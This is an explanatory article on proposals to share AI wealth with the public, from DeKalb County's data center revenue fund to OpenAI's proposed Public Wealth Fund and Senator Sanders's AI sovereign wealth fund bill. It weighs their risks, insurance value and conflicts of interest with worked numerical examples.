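In January 2026, Ted Terry, a commissioner in DeKalb County, Georgia, proposed that the county put half of its tax revenue from data centers into an "AI Tech Dividend Fund." According to WABE's *DeKalb considers creating a fund for data center revenue*, a quarter of the revenue would go to libraries, services for older and younger residents, and beautification. Another quarter would go into the county's reserves until they could cover 90 days of operating costs. The proposal went to the commission's finance committee that month. The county was still writing zoning rules for data centers, and a developer had proposed a campus with 2 million square feet of server space.

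Neighborhoods within three miles of a data center or heavy industrial area would have priority for trails and help with energy costs, and the fund would also favor poorer areas. The fund could pay for home insulation and solar panels, scholarships, retraining, and forest buffers around industrial sites.

Despite its name, the DeKalb fund would pay no dividend and work more like a dedicated budget than a wealth fund. Alaska spends part of its fund's earnings and keeps the principal, while DeKalb would spend all the tax revenue except what it holds in reserve. Tax revenue from servers falls as the equipment ages, so the fund's spending would fall too unless companies kept replacing their machines.

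Other states have used temporary income to prepare for when it ends. North Dakota puts oil and gas taxes into a fund that pays for roads, bridges, tax relief and research into industries that could replace oil, according to the Virginia news site Cardinal News. Virginia spent part of its 1998 tobacco settlement money on broadband and other infrastructure in former tobacco counties.

Cardinal News also quotes a Brookings paper that proposes a "community equity endowment." A community or its representatives would invest in AI-related real estate alongside a data center developer, and both sides would put some of their shares in the project into a separate fund. The community would receive part of any windfall profit, and its members could choose to spend it on cash payments, emergency aid, grants to small businesses or savings accounts for children.

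An endowment of this kind could be worth a lot or nothing, because developers usually borrow much of the cost. Suppose a campus costs $1 billion, of which $700 million is debt, and the endowment owns 5% of the remaining $300 million, or $15 million:

| Value of the campus | Left after repaying the debt | Endowment's 5% |
|---|---|---|
| $1.2 billion | $500 million | $25 million |
| $1.0 billion | $300 million | $15 million |
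| $0.8 billion | $100 million | $5 million |
| $0.7 billion or less | Nothing | Nothing |

A 20% change in the value of the campus would change the endowment's value by two-thirds. The endowment also couldn't easily sell its shares, and the developer would know far more than the residents about what the shares were worth.

The same paper suggests that universities and states invest in AI companies' funding rounds and ask for early access to models in return. The hope is to repeat Stanford's success with an early stake in Google. A university that invested $10 million in Anthropic's $65 billion round in spring 2026 would have supplied about 0.015% of the money, so it would have had little bargaining power. It would have more influence with a small company, perhaps one founded by its own researchers, but most startups fail, so it would need stakes in many. If a region invests in local companies,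 those that succeed might also hire there.

### The national proposals of 2026

OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in the policy paper that accompanies its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The company calls its ideas "early and exploratory." According to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the fund would give every citizen a stake, including people with no investments. It would invest in AI developers and in other companies that use AI, and it could distribute the returns to households.

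In June 2026, news outlets reported that the White House had been discussing public stakes with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for more than a year. President Trump confirmed that officials were considering such ideas and spoke of giving "pieces" of the companies to the public, according to SiliconANGLE's *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (2026). OpenAI would donate the shares, reportedly 1% to 5% of the company, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. In early July, Altman was suggesting that every leading AI company give up 5%, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. None of these reports describes a signed agreement.

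The US government already owns shares in companies that supply the AI industry. In August 2025, it agreed to invest $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel for a 9.9% stake, at $20.47 a share, according to Chen's *The Big AI State*. In spring 2026, the Commerce Department agreed to give nine quantum computing companies $2.013 billion in exchange for shares. Income from these holdings goes back to the government with no set purpose, and no current rule would direct it to people harmed by AI, according to a July 2026 article in *Fortune*.

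On June 18, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which seeks a far larger public stake (Fortune, 2026). According to Boulard's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill Designed to Create Greater Public Ownership* (2026), it would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of AI companies with more than $200 million in annual revenue, including any that reach that level later. An independent commission would oversee the fund, and the public would have a say in the companies' decisions. Sanders says the fund could eventually be worth up to $7 trillion and pay for education, health care and housing.

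Companies would pay this tax in shares, not cash. For example, a company with 100 million shares could issue another 100 million and give them to the fund. Each existing investor would keep the same number of shares but own half as much of the company.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called in a June 26 essay for a national equity fund that would take a major ownership position in the AI economy and use the income to support workers whose jobs AI had replaced. He gave few details, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Gavin Newsom Proposes AI Equity Fund with Only a Few Details* (2026).

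| Fund or proposal | Source of the money | Payment by person or by place | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska Permanent Fund | Oil and mineral royalties | By person, among state residents, and through state services | Operating |
| DeKalb County fund | Half of data center tax revenue | By place, mostly near industrial sites | Proposed in January 2026 |
| Community equity endowment | Shares in a local project | By place, with residents choosing the use | Think tank proposal |
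| University stakes | The university's or state's own investments | To the institution | Think tank proposal |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Shares that AI companies donate | By person, nationwide | White House talks reported in June and July 2026 |
| Sanders's bill | One-time 50% tax on AI stock | By person, through national programs | Introduced in June 2026 |
| Newsom's equity fund | Federal ownership of AI shares | By person, for displaced workers | Outlined in June 2026 |

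The sums differ greatly. The 15 large private companies whose valuations PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association listed in June were together worth about $2.5 trillion. If each gave the fund a 5% stake, the fund would hold $125 billion. A 4% payout would be $5 billion a year, or about $15 for each of the country's roughly 340 million people. A $7 trillion fund with the same payout rate would pay about $820 per person. A region of 500,000 people would receive about $7 million a year from the smaller fund and $410 million from the larger one.

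Equal national payments to each person would still favor regions that own little AI. Suppose a region has 1% of the country's population and its residents own 0.5% of the country's AI shares. If the government took $7 trillion of shares from all owners, the region's residents would lose $35 billion in shares and gain a claim on $70 billion. People would also keep receiving these payments if they moved, whereas a trail or a retraining center helps only those who stay nearby.

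Newsom's plan falls between the two approaches. It would pay individuals, but a city that lost its call centers would have more recipients. The government would have to decide who had lost a job because of AI, which is difficult when an employer cuts staff for several reasons.

### Shares or a local data center

A region with money to invest could buy a stake in a local data center or shares in many companies. The diversified shares are usually the better investment. A data center depends on a few tenants, perhaps only one, and its chips lose most of their value within a few years. The host county already relies on the data center for tax revenue, so if the tenant leaves, a county that also owns a stake loses both tax revenue and money on its investment. Rochester would have faced the same problem if it had put its savings into Kodak.

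Economists disagree about whether model developers or hardware owners will earn the most in the long run, so a fund can also reduce its risk by holding shares in both. It can hold shares in companies that use AI too, as the fund OpenAI has proposed would.

Owning AI shares can also insure a region against AI itself. Growiec and colleagues cite work by Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood that makes this argument for spreading the ownership of AI companies widely. Suppose a city with many call centers would lose $50 million in wages if AI spread quickly and nothing if it disappointed, and that AI shares would double in the first case and halve in the second. If the city owns $50 million of AI shares, its results in millions of dollars are:

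| | AI spreads quickly | AI disappoints |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wages | −50 | 0 |
| Change in the value of the shares | +50 | −25 |
| **Total** | **0** | **−25** |

The worst case is a loss of $25 million instead of $50 million. The region's own data center would be less reliable insurance than AI shares, since AI could spread quickly while the tenant moved to a newer site. AI shares would be poor insurance for the Bay Area, where they would tend to rise and fall together with jobs.

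The shares would not give the region any construction work or a data center it could control. A country worried about losing access to foreign computers might accept a lower return in exchange for owning some, but a US county has little reason to do so.

### What a fall in share prices would do

Technology shares can lose much of their value quickly. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell by about a third in 2022. A fund that held only one part of the industry could lose even more.

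If chip company shares lost a quarter of their value, the $12.5 billion regional fund, if invested entirely in them, would shrink to about $9.4 billion, and a 4% payout would drop from $1,000 to $750 per person. If chip shares made up a tenth of the fund and its other holdings kept their value, the payout would be $975.

A five-year average like Alaska's would spread out the cut. After one year at the lower value, even the fund that held only chip shares would pay $950. Payments would fall to $750 only if prices stayed low for five years. The delay gives a government time to adjust its budget, but a fund that loses a quarter of its value still has to gain a third to recover.

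The Alaska Permanent Fund's managers chose to hold less in expensive software and technology shares than their benchmark, the mix of investments they use to judge their performance. Their chief investment officer, Marcus Frampton, said this was the main reason for weaker recent results, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation. In the year to June 2026, the fund earned 12.42% and the benchmark 12.90%, a difference of roughly $400 million on a fund that started the year at about $85 billion. Holding less in technology shares costs the fund money when they rise and reduces its losses when they fall.

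AI shares can also fall while AI keeps spreading, which weakens the insurance argument. Investors may sell because interest rates rise or because they doubt that spending on data centers will pay off, neither of which makes AI worse at office work. A call center could replace its staff with AI in the same month that the city's AI shares lost a quarter of their value. Competition among AI companies could keep shares down for longer, since low prices would cut profits while speeding up adoption.

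Futurism similarly objects that OpenAI's plan would tie the public's wellbeing to the AI industry's booms and busts instead of expanding unemployment insurance or other tested programs. A national fund built mainly from donated AI shares would be especially exposed to those swings. Shares in private companies are hard to sell, and their official value comes from the latest funding round, so it may be out of date.

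### Objections and replies

A government that both regulates an AI company and owns part of it loses money when a safety rule lowers the company's value. If a rule cut share prices by 10%, a $125 billion fund would lose $12.5 billion and a $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion. Boulard reports that Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, says Sanders's bill would leave control with the "tech oligarchs" and give the government a conflict of interest. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises the same concern about the White House talks.

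The companies may want this conflict. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. Owners who give away 5% of a company break even if the government's involvement raises its value by about 5.3%. A promise of gentler rules or a rescue in a crisis could easily be worth that much.

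Owning shares in a few AI companies would give the government a greater conflict of interest in regulating them than taxing their profits does. The government already receives 21 cents of each extra dollar of taxable profit through the corporate tax, yet few people conclude that it can't regulate business. But the tax applies to every industry, and its revenue doesn't depend on the survival of a few named companies. A fund with separate managers, a broad mix of shares and no voting rights would reduce the conflict, but without votes it could not give the public the say in company decisions that Sanders wants.

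A county that owns part of its local data center has a conflict of interest, because enforcing noise and water limits can reduce the county's own income. The conflict is much smaller if the county owns a worldwide mix of shares, since its decisions about one site hardly affect the fund.

Elected officials who control a fund could spend the money too quickly, reward supporters or choose investments for political reasons. Chen criticizes the Trump administration's habit of making deals with individual companies, but argues for redirecting state power rather than retreating from it. Alaska's rules have reduced these risks only in part. The state constitution has kept legislators from spending the principal, and the 5% limit makes the yearly draw predictable. Neither rule settles how to split the draw between dividends and services, and legislators have repeatedly favored services.

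This is hard to call a failure, since residents use the services and elect the legislators. A guaranteed dividend would require a constitutional amendment. Supporters of Alaska's dividend originally hoped it would give residents a reason to protect the fund. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) similarly argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of public stakes in companies overlook the "civic dividends" of such stakes.

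The magazine *Reason* faults Sanders's bill for making companies create and surrender shares whatever their shareholders want. A large mandatory stake could also deter investment. Suppose an investor puts $100 million into a startup that has a one-in-ten chance of becoming worth 20 times as much and will otherwise fail. Her expected return is $200 million. If she must give up half of any success, it falls to $100 million, and she might as well keep the cash. If she gave up only 5%, it would be $190 million.

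A one-time tax on existing companies can't discourage past investment, but this tax would also apply to new companies as they grew, so founders could respond by moving abroad. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal to base each company's contribution on its sales within the country, so that moving the head office would not avoid it. They add that any such plan would work better if countries coordinated. A regional fund that buys shares on the stock market avoids the problem because it doesn't tax the companies.

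A government could more simply tax AI profits and send everyone an equal payment, without owning any shares. In the model Growiec and colleagues use, this can produce the same distribution of income as giving everyone a share of the capital. But the payments would have to rise with capital income, and owners would have reason to lobby for slower increases. With shares, payments grow automatically as the companies do. Individuals would have to be barred from selling their stakes, or ownership would become concentrated again.

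While the leading AI labs are unprofitable, a profit tax collects nothing from them, but a shareholder gains as soon as other investors expect profits. That gain can disappear before the fund sells its shares.

A county can't tax the profits of a company in San Francisco, but it can buy the company's shares once they are listed. The money has to come from taxes, host payments or cuts elsewhere. A fund is therefore one way to use local tax revenue from data centers, not a replacement for those taxes, and it competes with repairs and schools. If a county invested at a 5% return while borrowing at 4.5% to fix its water system, it would gain only half a percentage point a year in exchange for the risk of market losses like those of 2022.
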